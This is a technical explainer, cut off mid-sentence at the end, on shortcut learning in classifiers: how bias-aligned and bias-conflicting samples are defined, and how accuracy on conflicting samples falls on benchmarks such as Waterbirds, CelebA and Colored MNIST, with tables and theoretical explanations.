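# Bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples: why models trained mostly on aligned data fail when the correlation changes

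## What makes a sample bias-aligned or bias-conflicting

A classifier is a machine-learning model that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Its training set is *biased* when a feature irrelevant to the task accompanies the label in most examples. For instance, nearly all photographs labelled "boat" may show water. Samples that follow this pattern are *bias-aligned*, and those that break it, such as a photograph of a boat in a dry dock, are *bias-conflicting*. Bias in this sense does not necessarily involve prejudice, although in some datasets the irrelevant feature is a person's sex or race.

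The irrelevant feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. Researchers have many names for it, including spurious feature, bias attribute and, most plainly, *shortcut feature*. The *intended feature*, which some papers call the core or stable feature, defines the label in every setting (for boats, roughly, the hull). Models that learn mostly from aligned samples often score well on average but badly on conflicting samples, and their accuracy drops when the correlation changes. Researchers disagree about why, but their explanations all make claims about these two kinds of sample.

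### Birds on land and water

The usual test case is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another, so they could control the background. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The label is the kind of bird, the shortcut is the background, and each combination of the two is a *group*. The training counts below come from *ExMap* (2024).

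| Bird (label) | Background (shortcut) | Training images | Kind of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | Aligned |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | Aligned |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | Conflicting |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | Conflicting |

The two aligned groups hold 4,555 of the 4,795 images, so the *aligned share* of the training data is 95%.

Later papers commonly start from the definition in *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). Each input has several attributes, one of which is the target $y$ that the model should predict. The dataset is biased if another attribute $a_b$ nearly determines the target, written $H(y \mid a_b) \approx 0$, and if there is a rule $g_b$ that uses $a_b$ instead of the intended feature. A sample is bias-aligned when $g_b$ classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting when $g_b$ misclassifies it. In Waterbirds, $g_b$ is the rule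 "water means waterbird, land means landbird".

The conditional entropy $H(y \mid a_b)$ is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. On the counts above, knowing the background reduces the uncertainty about the bird from 0.78 bits to 0.24 bits. That is a large drop, but 0.24 is not very close to zero, so the condition works only loosely. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection, which is that entropy measures how predictable a label is rather than how much the attribute changes the prediction. If 90% of all images have a positive label, but only 10% of those with a certain background do, the entropy is the same in both cases even though the background has reversed the odds. They therefore measure the divergence between the label's overall distribution and its distribution given each value of the attribute.

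Nam and colleagues define the two kinds of sample without referring to a trained model. A photo of a pelican in front of bamboo is bias-conflicting even if the pelican is sharp, well lit and easy to recognise, and even if the model being tested ignores backgrounds.

A sample is bias-aligned or bias-conflicting only with respect to a particular shortcut. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, illustrate this with Multi-Color MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with one colour on the left and another on the right, both correlated with the digit. An image can be aligned for the left colour and conflicting for the right, so they report accuracy separately for all four combinations of aligned and conflicting.

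### Where the definitions differ

When a dataset has two shortcuts, the number of conflicting samples depends on whether a sample must conflict with at least one shortcut or with both. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars in which the task is to tell urban cars (sedans, hatchbacks) from country cars (trucks, vans). Each picture has a background and an added object, such as a fire plug or a cow. Each of these matches the type of car 95% of the time, independently of the other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the pictures, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The training set has 8,000 images, according to the *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) supplement. So 400 images conflict with the background and 400 with the object, 780 conflict with at least one of them, and 20 conflict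 with both. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, use digits with two colours and count a sample as conflicting if it conflicts with at least one.

Papers also differ in how they classify samples in which the shortcut is missing. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) say they follow Nam and colleagues, but define an aligned sample as one that includes the bias attribute and a conflicting sample as one without it. This change of wording makes no difference for Waterbirds, because a waterbird that is not on water is on land, which is associated with landbirds.

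It does matter for MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that Sagawa and colleagues also used. The task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" and "nothing" are more common in contradictions. A contradiction without such a word is conflicting on Lee and colleagues' wording, because the shortcut is absent, but nothing in the pair suggests a wrong answer. The shortcut does suggest a wrong answer when the second sentence follows from the first (an entailment) and contains "never". Entailments with negation are much rarer than contradictions without it, and are the smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 training examples.

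Kuang and colleagues deal with this by adding a third category, *bias-neutral*. They collect into a set $B$ the shortcut values whose association with the label exceeds a threshold, and let $g$ map each of these values to its associated class. A sample whose shortcut value is in $B$ is aligned if its label is the one $g$ gives and conflicting otherwise. A sample whose value is not in $B$ is neutral. In the purpose-built benchmarks that Kuang and colleagues examined, every sample has a value in $B$, so none are neutral. In COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which skateboards are associated with men, only 8% of samples have a value in $B$ at a threshold of 0.1. In COMPAS, a set of criminal-risk scores in which race is associated with the score, 15% do. The two-way split therefore covers every sample mainly in datasets that researchers designed that way, which is a fair reason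 for caution about applying results from such benchmarks to natural data.

With ten digits and ten colours there are 100 groups, of which 10 are aligned and 90 conflicting, and the conflicting groups for each digit point to nine different wrong answers. Two samples from different classes can then have the same shortcut value and both be conflicting. If red goes with the digit 1, for example, a red 3 and a red 7 are both conflicting. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) calls a sample aligned if it follows the dominant correlation in the training data, and states that one of two such samples must be aligned and the other conflicting. That is true when there are only two classes, as with a waterbird and a landbird on the same lake, but not when there are ten.

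Other definitions are looser. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) describes aligned samples as those whose bias attributes are "highly correlated" with the target and conflicting samples as "weakly correlated". But correlation is a property of a collection, not of a single picture. Nam and colleagues' definition is the easiest of these to apply consistently, because it sorts every sample once the rule is written down.

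### Other names for the same split

Much of the literature doesn't use the words aligned and conflicting. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias as headings for work on much the same problem. Work on group robustness uses the terms *majority* and *minority groups*. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) write the label and the shortcut each as $+1$ or $-1$. The two agree in the majority groups and differ in the minority groups, so the "majority fraction" is the share of aligned samples. *Just Train Twice* (2021) applies the same names to Waterbirds, where the minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) uses both sets of terms in one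 sentence.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, use the terms *shortcut group* and *leftover group* instead. They define these groups using the classifier that best predicts the label from the shortcut alone, given the training data. The samples it classifies correctly form the shortcut group, and the rest form the leftover group.

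In most benchmarks these names all refer to the same samples, but they can refer to different samples when one class is rare. If a dataset has 100 waterbirds and 2,000 landbirds, again with 95% of each on the expected background, water appears behind 95 waterbirds and 100 landbirds. The best guess from the background is then "landbird" even when the background is water. Puli and colleagues' definition therefore puts all 100 waterbirds in the leftover group, including the 95 on water that would count as aligned under the rule "water means waterbird".

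### What training minimises

*Standard training*, which the literature also calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training samples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for input $x_i$, and the loss $\ell$ is larger the further that output is from the label $y_i$. Every example has the same weight in the sum, whatever its group. In Waterbirds, the 240 conflicting images together have 5% of the weight, and the 56 waterbirds on land have just over 1%.

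When there are two classes, with labels $+1$ and $-1$, the model can output a single score whose sign is its prediction. The *margin* of a sample is the label times the score, $y f_\theta(x)$. It is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the model is more confident. The usual loss, log-loss, depends on the margin alone:

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-y f_\theta(x)}\right)$$

A margin of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a margin of −3 gives a loss of about 3.05. The loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so a sample the model already classifies correctly still changes the parameters slightly during training. Several competing explanations start from this fact.

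### What a test score measures

A *correlation shift* is a change between training and test in how the shortcut correlates with the label. In an example from Puli and colleagues, the shortcut matches the label with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 in testing, while the intended feature determines the label in both. A milder shift only removes the correlation, giving a *balanced test set*, where the shortcut carries no information about the label. Nam and colleagues build theirs with equal numbers of samples for every combination of target and shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, which also removes the correlation, even if one kind of bird remains more common.

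The effect of such shifts on a score follows from simple bookkeeping. Let $q$ be the aligned share of the set on which one tests the model. If every sample is either aligned or conflicting, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = q \times \text{accuracy on aligned} + (1-q) \times \text{accuracy on conflicting}$$

A two-class model that uses only the shortcut gets every aligned sample right and every conflicting sample wrong, so its average accuracy equals $q$, the fraction of aligned samples. It scores 95% when $q$ is 0.95, 50% when $q$ is 0.5 and 5% when $q$ is 0.05. The model follows the same rule in all three tests and only the mixture of samples changes, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the model had broken down.

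Conversely, a single average says little about which rule a model follows. At $q = 0.95$, a model that is right on 95% of both kinds of sample scores 95%, exactly like the model that knows nothing but backgrounds. What separates the two is the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy, and the average moves with $q$ in proportion to that gap. (To carry the two accuracies over from one test set to another, one must also assume that they stay put. They need not if, for instance, the new set has a different ratio of waterbirds on land to landbirds on water.)

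The number of classes also matters. In a balanced set with ten digits and ten colours, only one sample in ten is aligned, so a model that uses only colour scores 10%. In a balanced version of Waterbirds, which has two classes and two backgrounds, a model that uses only the background scores 50%. Accuracy on the balanced set therefore depends much more on conflicting samples in Colored MNIST, the one-colour version of the digit task, than in Waterbirds.

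Reported "average accuracy" is sometimes a weighted average of group accuracies rather than the average over the test images. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measure accuracy in each group of their balanced test set and then weight the groups by their shares of the *training* data, which puts $q$ back at 0.95. This is why standard training can average 97.3% on Waterbirds with 60.0% accuracy on the worst group. Lee and colleagues point out that the same weighting distorts model selection, because the average over a biased validation set mostly reflects the aligned samples. They propose selecting models by the harmonic mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy, which is zero for a model that uses only the shortcut.

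The more common remedy is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It can be lower than the accuracy on all conflicting samples together, since a model may handle landbirds on water but fail on waterbirds on land. If the proportions of the groups change but the kinds of images within each group stay the same, overall accuracy will not fall below worst-group accuracy, because it is a weighted average of the group accuracies and so cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

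The measure is less informative when there are several shortcuts. Li and colleagues object that in UrbanCars, which has two, it covers only the groups where both shortcuts fail, so it cannot show which one a model depends on. They average accuracy across groups, weighted by their training proportions, and report how far accuracy drops below that average in three cases: where only the background is unusual, where only the object is, and where both are.

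## How much accuracy falls on conflicting samples

Most measurements of the failure come from five datasets. In Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, the experimenter sets the share of aligned samples. In Waterbirds, that share is 95%. In CelebA and MultiNLI, the correlation was already in the data researchers collected.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Training samples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
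| Colored MNIST | Digit (10 classes) | Colour (10) | 60,000 | About 3 images at 99.5% aligned |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object (10 classes) | Type of image damage (10) | 50,000 | About 3 images at 99.5% aligned |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Sex | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | Negation word | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |

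To make Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues picked ten colours at random, paired each with a digit and varied the shade slightly from image to image. Corrupted CIFAR-10 uses small photographs of objects and pairs each kind of object with a type of image damage. One of its two versions uses effects such as snow, fog and JPEG compression, and the other uses mostly noise and blur.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which the correlation between sex and blond hair is lopsided. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men in the training set, so 94% of the blond people are women. But the people who are not blond are split almost evenly between 71,629 women and 66,874 men. The rule "women are blond, men are not" is therefore right for only 55% of the training set, far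 below the 95% for Waterbirds. Being male does predict not being blond, which is true of 98% of the men.

MultiNLI is similarly imbalanced. Only 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, and 76% of those pairs are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without such a word.

### Accuracy as the aligned share rises

Nam and colleagues made some of the early systematic measurements in 2020. They used standard training and varied only the share of aligned samples. They trained a small fully connected network on the digits and a 20-layer convolutional network on the objects. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

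| Aligned share | Colored MNIST, conflicting | Colored MNIST, balanced test set | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (first version), conflicting | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (second version), conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75.2 | 77.6 | 39.4 | 35.0 |
| 98% | 58.1 | 62.3 | 22.7 | 20.5 |
| 99% | 44.8 | 50.3 | 14.2 | 12.1 |
| 99.5% | 28.2 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 10.0 |

The same kinds of network reach 96.4% accuracy on the digits and 80.0% on the first set of objects when the training data have no such correlation, so they can learn both tasks well.

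On Colored MNIST, accuracy on conflicting images falls by roughly 13 to 17 points each time the conflicting share halves. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, most of the drop has already occurred when 95% of the training images are aligned, and the curve flattens as accuracy nears 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

The bookkeeping identity for average accuracy provides a check on these numbers. The balanced test set is 10% aligned, so if the model gets every aligned image right, the 99% row for Colored MNIST should give

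$$0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 44.83 = 50.35$$

and the reported figure is 50.34. The other three Colored MNIST rows agree just as closely, so practically all the errors are on conflicting images. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the rows up to 99% imply an accuracy of about 98% or 99% on aligned images. The 99.5% rows don't fit. They imply that aligned accuracy suddenly drops to about 84%, which is hard to believe when aligned images are more plentiful than ever. Perhaps the two accuracies come from different points in training. If aligned accuracy was really close to 100%, accuracy on conflicting images at 99.5% was nearer 8% or 9% than 10%.

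By the same identity, the model trained on 95% aligned data would have averaged 98.8% accuracy on new digits with the same mixture as its training data, and the one trained on 99.5% aligned data would have averaged 99.6%. Average accuracy rises while accuracy on conflicting images falls from 75% to 28%.

The training set in these experiments has a fixed size, so raising the aligned share from 95% to 99.5% also cuts the number of conflicting digits from 3,000 to 300. Some of the lost accuracy may come from having fewer conflicting digits. This can't explain the whole loss, because Nam and colleagues reach 63.5% accuracy on conflicting digits by training on the same data with a modified method.

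### How far the pattern holds elsewhere

De Moura Matos and colleagues give more recent figures for Corrupted CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer image network) pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its accuracy on a balanced test set is 47.2, 33.4, 26.9 and 22.0% as the aligned share rises through the same four values. These scores are only two to four points higher than those of the smaller 2020 network, which was not pretrained.

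The level of accuracy varies much more between tasks. In BiasedMNIST the colour is in the background rather than on the digit. De Moura Matos and colleagues report balanced accuracy on this dataset of 88.9% at an aligned share of 99%, 75.1% at 99.5% and 66.1% at 99.7%. The first two figures are about 40 points above those for Colored MNIST at the same shares. The network is also different (convolutional rather than fully connected), so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the data. Accuracy falls as the aligned share rises, but the share alone does not determine how low it gets.

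Accuracy also depends on which shortcut a sample conflicts with. On Multi-Color MNIST, where each digit image has a colour on each side, a model with standard training correctly classifies 97.2% of the images that conflict only with the right-hand colour, 30.3% of those that conflict only with the left-hand colour, and 5.2% of those that conflict with both.

Nam and colleagues also held the aligned share at 99% and varied the severity of the image damage. Balanced accuracy on the first Corrupted CIFAR-10 set fell from 35.4% at the mildest of four levels to 22.7% at the most severe. Severe damage makes the shortcut more obvious but also obscures the object, so this result has at least two possible causes. Their separate figures for conflicting images in this experiment need caution, because the 44.2% they report at the mildest level would by itself put balanced accuracy at 39.8% or higher,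 above the 35.4% they report. When they had the model name the colour instead of the digit, accuracy hardly fell.

In the most extreme case, the training data contain no conflicting samples. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, trained networks on fully aligned versions of four datasets. Two of these datasets are new to this report. In BFFHQ, the task is to tell young faces from old and the shortcut is sex. In Dogs & Cats, the shortcut is fur colour.

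| Dataset, 100% aligned | Accuracy on aligned | Accuracy on conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.96% | 0.56% |
| Waterbirds | 95.1% | 21.7% |
| Dogs & Cats | 97.3% | 20.0% |
| BFFHQ | 99.3% | 38.0% |

The labels of a fully aligned training set match both features equally well, so a network could fit Colored MNIST using only the digit's shape or only its colour. In practice the network learns almost exactly the colour rule, which would score 0% on conflicting images. The three photographic tasks have two classes each, and their conflicting accuracies are below the 50% expected from guessing but well above zero, so these networks do not follow the shortcut in every case.

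### Groups that the model fits in training and misses in testing

Sagawa and colleagues tested much larger networks in 2019. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and the pretrained language model BERT on MultiNLI until the networks fit nearly every training example.

| Dataset | Average test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
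| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |

In all three datasets, the worst group at test is also the smallest group in training: waterbirds on land, blond men, and entailments with negation. The CelebA figure is based on only 180 test photographs of blond men. The model got 74 of them right, which gives a standard error of nearly four points, much smaller than the 54-point gap between the average and the worst group.

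CelebA gives a second reason to doubt that scarcity explains everything. The model does worse on blond men, who have 1,387 training examples, than on waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, which have only 56. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but 1,387 examples are few only relative to the other 161,000 in CelebA's training set.

The training column shows that the model classifies all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly, yet it misclassifies 40% of new images of the same kind. If it had simply adopted the rule "water means waterbird", it would have got the training images wrong too. The groups differ in how well the model's training accuracy carries over to new samples.

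Sagawa and colleagues also report results from stopping standard training early. After one epoch (one pass through the data), worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 7.1% in training and 6.7% in testing, close to the background rule's expected accuracy. After 300 epochs, it is 100% in training and 60% in testing. So the model learns something useful about waterbirds on land after the first epoch, though much less than its training accuracy suggests. On MultiNLI, training for 20 epochs instead of 3 raises worst-group training accuracy from 78.6% to 99.9%, but test accuracy barely changes, going from 66.0% to 65.7%.

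A strong penalty on large weights, a standard way to discourage a model from fitting individual examples, lowers accuracy on the worst group further. On Waterbirds, the penalised model averages 97.6% accuracy in training but reaches only 35.7% on its worst group, and that group's accuracy falls to 21.3% in testing. When the model cannot fit every example, standard training loses accuracy on the rare group first, because that group contributes so little to the average loss.

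Newer image models have the same weakness. A small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, averages 90.8% accuracy on Waterbirds with standard training but gets 67.1% on the worst group (*Let Samples Speak*, 2025).

### Eight images per minority group

The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used groups as small as eight, arguing that medical datasets are often small and heavily biased. They mainly wanted to compare repair methods, but they first measured nine models under standard training.

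They used five tasks, each with two classes. The simplest, Squares, is synthetic. The model must classify a small red square as dark or bright, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. Two tasks use CelebA portraits. In one, the label is whether the person is smiling, and the shortcut is the opacity of a watermark added in the corner. The other uses the familiar pairing of blond hair and sex. Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals whose images have different tints. In Follicles, the task is to distinguish primordial from growing ovarian follicles. The number of cell layers defines the class, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so size is a naturally occurring shortcut.

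Every task except Follicles has two training sets. In the *symmetric* design, each of the two aligned groups has 49% of the images and each of the two conflicting groups has 1%. The *asymmetric* design has a correlation in only one class. In Squares, for example, half of the dark squares have a bright background and half a dark one, while 98% of the bright squares have a bright background. Only bright squares on dark backgrounds are rare, at 1% of the data. This resembles CelebA's natural imbalance, in which only blond men are rare.

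Each of these sets has 800 training images and 200 held-out validation images, so a 1% group has eight images for training and two for validation. Follicles was too small to resample, so they kept its natural proportions, in which 82% of the 1,507 images follow the rule that large follicles are growing. For each dataset, they trained a ResNet-18 from random weights for up to 300 epochs and kept the checkpoint (saved model state) with the highest average validation accuracy.

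| Dataset and design | Average, validation | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Mean of the four groups, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 97.5% | 100% | 1.8% | 51.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 92.0% | 100% | 12.0% | 68.1% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 94.0% | 12.5% | 7.3% | 51.3% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 77.5% | 100% | 1.0% | 59.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 92.0% | 100% | 38.2% | 72.7% |
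| Blond, asymmetric | 89.0% | 100% | 40.6% | 76.2% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 99.0% | 100% | 9.2% | 55.3% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 88.5% | 100% | 42.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 89.3% | 49.4% | 48.1% | 72.5% |

Seven of the nine models classify every training image correctly, including all the rare ones. Four of the nine score below 10% on their worst group at test, including three of the seven with perfect training accuracy. The gap between training accuracy and worst-group test accuracy is much larger than in Waterbirds, where the model still classified most of the new waterbirds on land correctly.

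Two numbers, the brightness of the square and of the background, describe almost everything in a Squares image, so Delzer and Bender could plot such a model's prediction for every combination. An ideal model would switch from "dark" to "bright" at a fixed brightness of the square, whatever the background. The model from the symmetric design switches almost entirely according to the background, even though it classified all 16 conflicting training images correctly. Fitting those images therefore had almost no effect on its predictions for other conflicting images.

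Accuracy depends on how rare a particular combination is, as well as on the total number of conflicting samples. Judging Squares by the background alone is right for only 74% of the asymmetric training set, because a quarter of the data consists of dark squares on bright backgrounds. Yet the model correctly classifies only 12.0% of bright squares on dark backgrounds, which make up 1% of the training set, while its accuracy on the other three groups averages 87%. Those three include the dark squares on bright backgrounds, which also conflict with the background rule but have 200 training images instead of eight. In the symmetric designs and in Colored MNIST, every conflicting group is rare, so the effect of a group's rarity cannot be separated from the effect of the total number of conflicting samples.

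### Why validation did not catch it

Delzer and Bender gave their validation sets the same bias as the training sets, as a random split of the available data usually would. In the symmetric design, only four of the 200 validation images are conflicting, so a model that ignores the intended feature can score 98%. The validation accuracies of 97.5% for Squares and 99.0% for Camelyon17 therefore didn't show that the models would fail on balanced test sets, where they scored 51.1% and 55.3%, little better than chance.

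Choosing by average accuracy can also favour a checkpoint that has not fitted the rare images. In the symmetric Smiling task, the checkpoint with the best validation score classified only three of the 16 conflicting training images correctly, judging by its training averages. Knowing the groups would have helped only a little, because the measured accuracy for a group with two validation images can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

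Seo and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on the choice of checkpoint. When the Waterbirds training set is fully aligned, the checkpoint that scores best on similarly biased validation data classifies 21.7% of conflicting images correctly. The best checkpoint for conflicting images classifies 34.2% correctly, with accuracy on aligned images only 1.4 points lower. But they could find that checkpoint only by looking at the conflicting test images, a selection method also used in several earlier papers. Published results can therefore differ by ten points or more because of the selection rule alone.

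But a better selection rule does not remove the failure. Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to choose among many settings for standard training, and they balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set, which they acknowledge is not typical. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 60.0% to 63.7% on Waterbirds, from 41.1% to 47.8% on CelebA and from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI, which left nearly all of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy.

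Accuracy on conflicting samples falls steeply as they become rarer in the training set, even when the network can do the intended task well and hundreds of conflicting samples remain. A model can also fit every conflicting sample it trains on and still get most new ones wrong. An explanation of the failure has to account for both patterns.

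## The view that the shortcut is useful information and the shift is to blame

According to the oldest explanation, training works as designed, and accuracy falls only because the correlation changes between training and test. If the intended feature is noisy or partly hidden, the shortcut supplies information that the intended feature lacks, so the predictor with the lowest average loss on data like the training data uses both.

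This view is still current. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) reflects it by defining a spurious feature as one that, during training, carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, but carries none during deployment.

### An example with Bayes' rule

Suppose there are two equally common classes, $+1$ and $-1$. The intended feature $u$ agrees with the label 80% of the time and the shortcut $a$ agrees 95% of the time, independently of each other once the label is fixed. Bayes' rule then multiplies the evidence from the two features:

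$$\frac{P(y=+1 \mid u,a)}{P(y=-1 \mid u,a)} = \frac{P(u \mid y=+1)}{P(u \mid y=-1)} \times \frac{P(a \mid y=+1)}{P(a \mid y=-1)}$$

An intended feature that points to $+1$ multiplies the odds of $+1$ by $0.80/0.20 = 4$, and a shortcut that points to $+1$ multiplies them by $0.95/0.05 = 19$. When both point to the same class, the odds for that class are 76 to 1. When they disagree, the odds are 19 to 4 in favour of the shortcut's class, a probability of 83%. The optimal predictor therefore always picks the shortcut's class, and the intended feature changes only the probability assigned to that class.

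| Test data | Optimal predictor for the training data | Intended feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training (shortcut right 95% of the time) | 95% | 80% |
| Balanced (50%) | 50% | 80% |
| Reversed (5%) | 5% | 80% |

Ignoring the shortcut would lower accuracy by 15 points on data like the training data and raise it by 75 points after the reversal. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the optimal predictor for that distribution would stay the same.

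In practice the evidence from an intended feature varies, since some birds are easier to make out than others. *Complexity Matters* (2024) shows that the optimal score from the shortcut alone is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ in favor of the shortcut's class, where $q$ is the aligned share. A predictor that combines the two features optimally gets a conflicting sample right only if the intended feature's evidence outweighs that score, which is 2.9 when $q$ is 95% and 5.3 when it is 99.5%. Suppose the intended feature equals the label plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes it 97.7% accurate on its own. The optimal predictor's accuracy on conflicting samples is then 90% when $q$ is 95% and 75% when it is 99.5%. This view therefore predicts that accuracy on conflicting samples falls as they become rarer. Nam and colleagues measured a much steeper fall on Colored MNIST,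 from 75% to 28%, but their task has ten classes and the comparison is only rough.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a different version of Colored MNIST in which colour is useful information during training, because it predicts the label better than shape can. The label marks whether a digit is below five, but they flipped it at random for 25% of the images, so shape can predict it at most 75% of the time. They coloured the images red or green to match the resulting label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other. A network with standard training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on test images, where colour matched the label only 10% of the time. Predicting from colour alone would have given 85% and 10%. The same kind of network trained on grey images reached 73.0% on the test set.

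However, noise in the intended feature does not always lead to wrong answers. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces this task to two inputs, shape and colour, each $+1$ or $-1$. When shape is right 90% of the time and colour only 75% or 80%, the predictor with the lowest squared loss gives the class that shape indicates. Its output has magnitude 0.94 when colour agrees with shape and 0.45 when it doesn't. Reversing the colour correlation increases the predictor's loss but leaves its accuracy at 90%. With two such inputs, the predictor fails on conflicting samples only if the shortcut is more reliable than the intended feature.

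### Reliance on the shortcut in regression

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse a case in which relying on the shortcut lowers the test loss even though the label depends only on the intended feature. Each input $z$ has an intended part $u$ and a shortcut part $a$, each consisting of $d$ numbers. The label is a linear function of $u$ plus independent noise. They fit it by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

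$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta^\top z_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

To measure reliance, they replace the intended part with an unrelated one, $\tilde u$, and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label:

$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde u, a),\, y\big)$$

For images, this means replacing the boat with a random object, keeping the water, and checking whether the model still predicts "boat". If the model does not use the shortcut, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero.

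Without a penalty, and with enough samples to determine the weights, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero on average over the label noise, however strongly the two parts are correlated. With a penalty, it is generally not zero. For example, suppose $u$ and $a$ are single numbers with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the label equals $u$. The exact solution has a weight of 1 on $u$ and 0 on $a$. With unlimited data and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best weights are 0.725 and 0.225, because splitting the weight between two correlated inputs reduces the penalty and lowers accuracy only slightly. This gives $\mathcal{C} = 0.225 \times 0.9 \approx 0.20$. A very large penalty shrinks both weights towards zero, which removes the model's reliance on the shortcut but also its ability to predict the label.

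Reliance also depends on how simple the shortcut is. Bombari and Mondelli measure simplicity by the largest eigenvalue of the shortcut's covariance matrix, which is its variance along the direction in which it varies most. The pixels of a plain blue background vary together, so a few directions hold most of their variance. The theory gives only an upper limit on reliance, which rises with the eigenvalue. But in an experiment with photographs of boats and trucks, reliance itself fell when they spread the variance of the backgrounds more evenly across directions.

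They also prove a trade-off between reliance on the shortcut and test loss on data like the training data. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, this loss falls at first, because the penalty limits overfitting to the label noise, but reliance on the shortcut rises over the same range. If the components of the intended part are uncorrelated with equal variance, and there are enough samples for the number of inputs, reliance is positive and still increasing at the value of $\lambda$ with the lowest test loss. Someone who tunes the penalty on held-out data with the usual correlation will therefore choose a model that uses the shortcut. This reliance causes error when the two parts become independent. If the outputs and labels have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error is then at least $2 - 2\sqrt{1-\mathcal{C}^2}$, or 0.4 when $\mathcal{C}$ is 0.6.

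A model can behave as though it had a penalty even when $\lambda$ is zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide network with a fixed random first layer, trained with $\lambda = 0$, makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression with a positive penalty. They also trained ordinary two-layer networks on coloured digits and on boats and trucks with almost no explicit penalty, and these networks relied on the shortcut too.

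These results support only part of the original view. The shortcut lowers the loss on familiar data, but here it adds no information about the label beyond what the intended part provides. With unlimited data and no penalty, linear regression would give it no weight. The shortcut is therefore useful here because the learner is limited, whereas in the Bayes example even a perfect learner would use it.

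### Tasks where the intended feature settles the label

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, object that the usual explanation depends on the intended feature being noisy. If each feature equals the label plus independent normal noise, with variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$, the optimal classifier is

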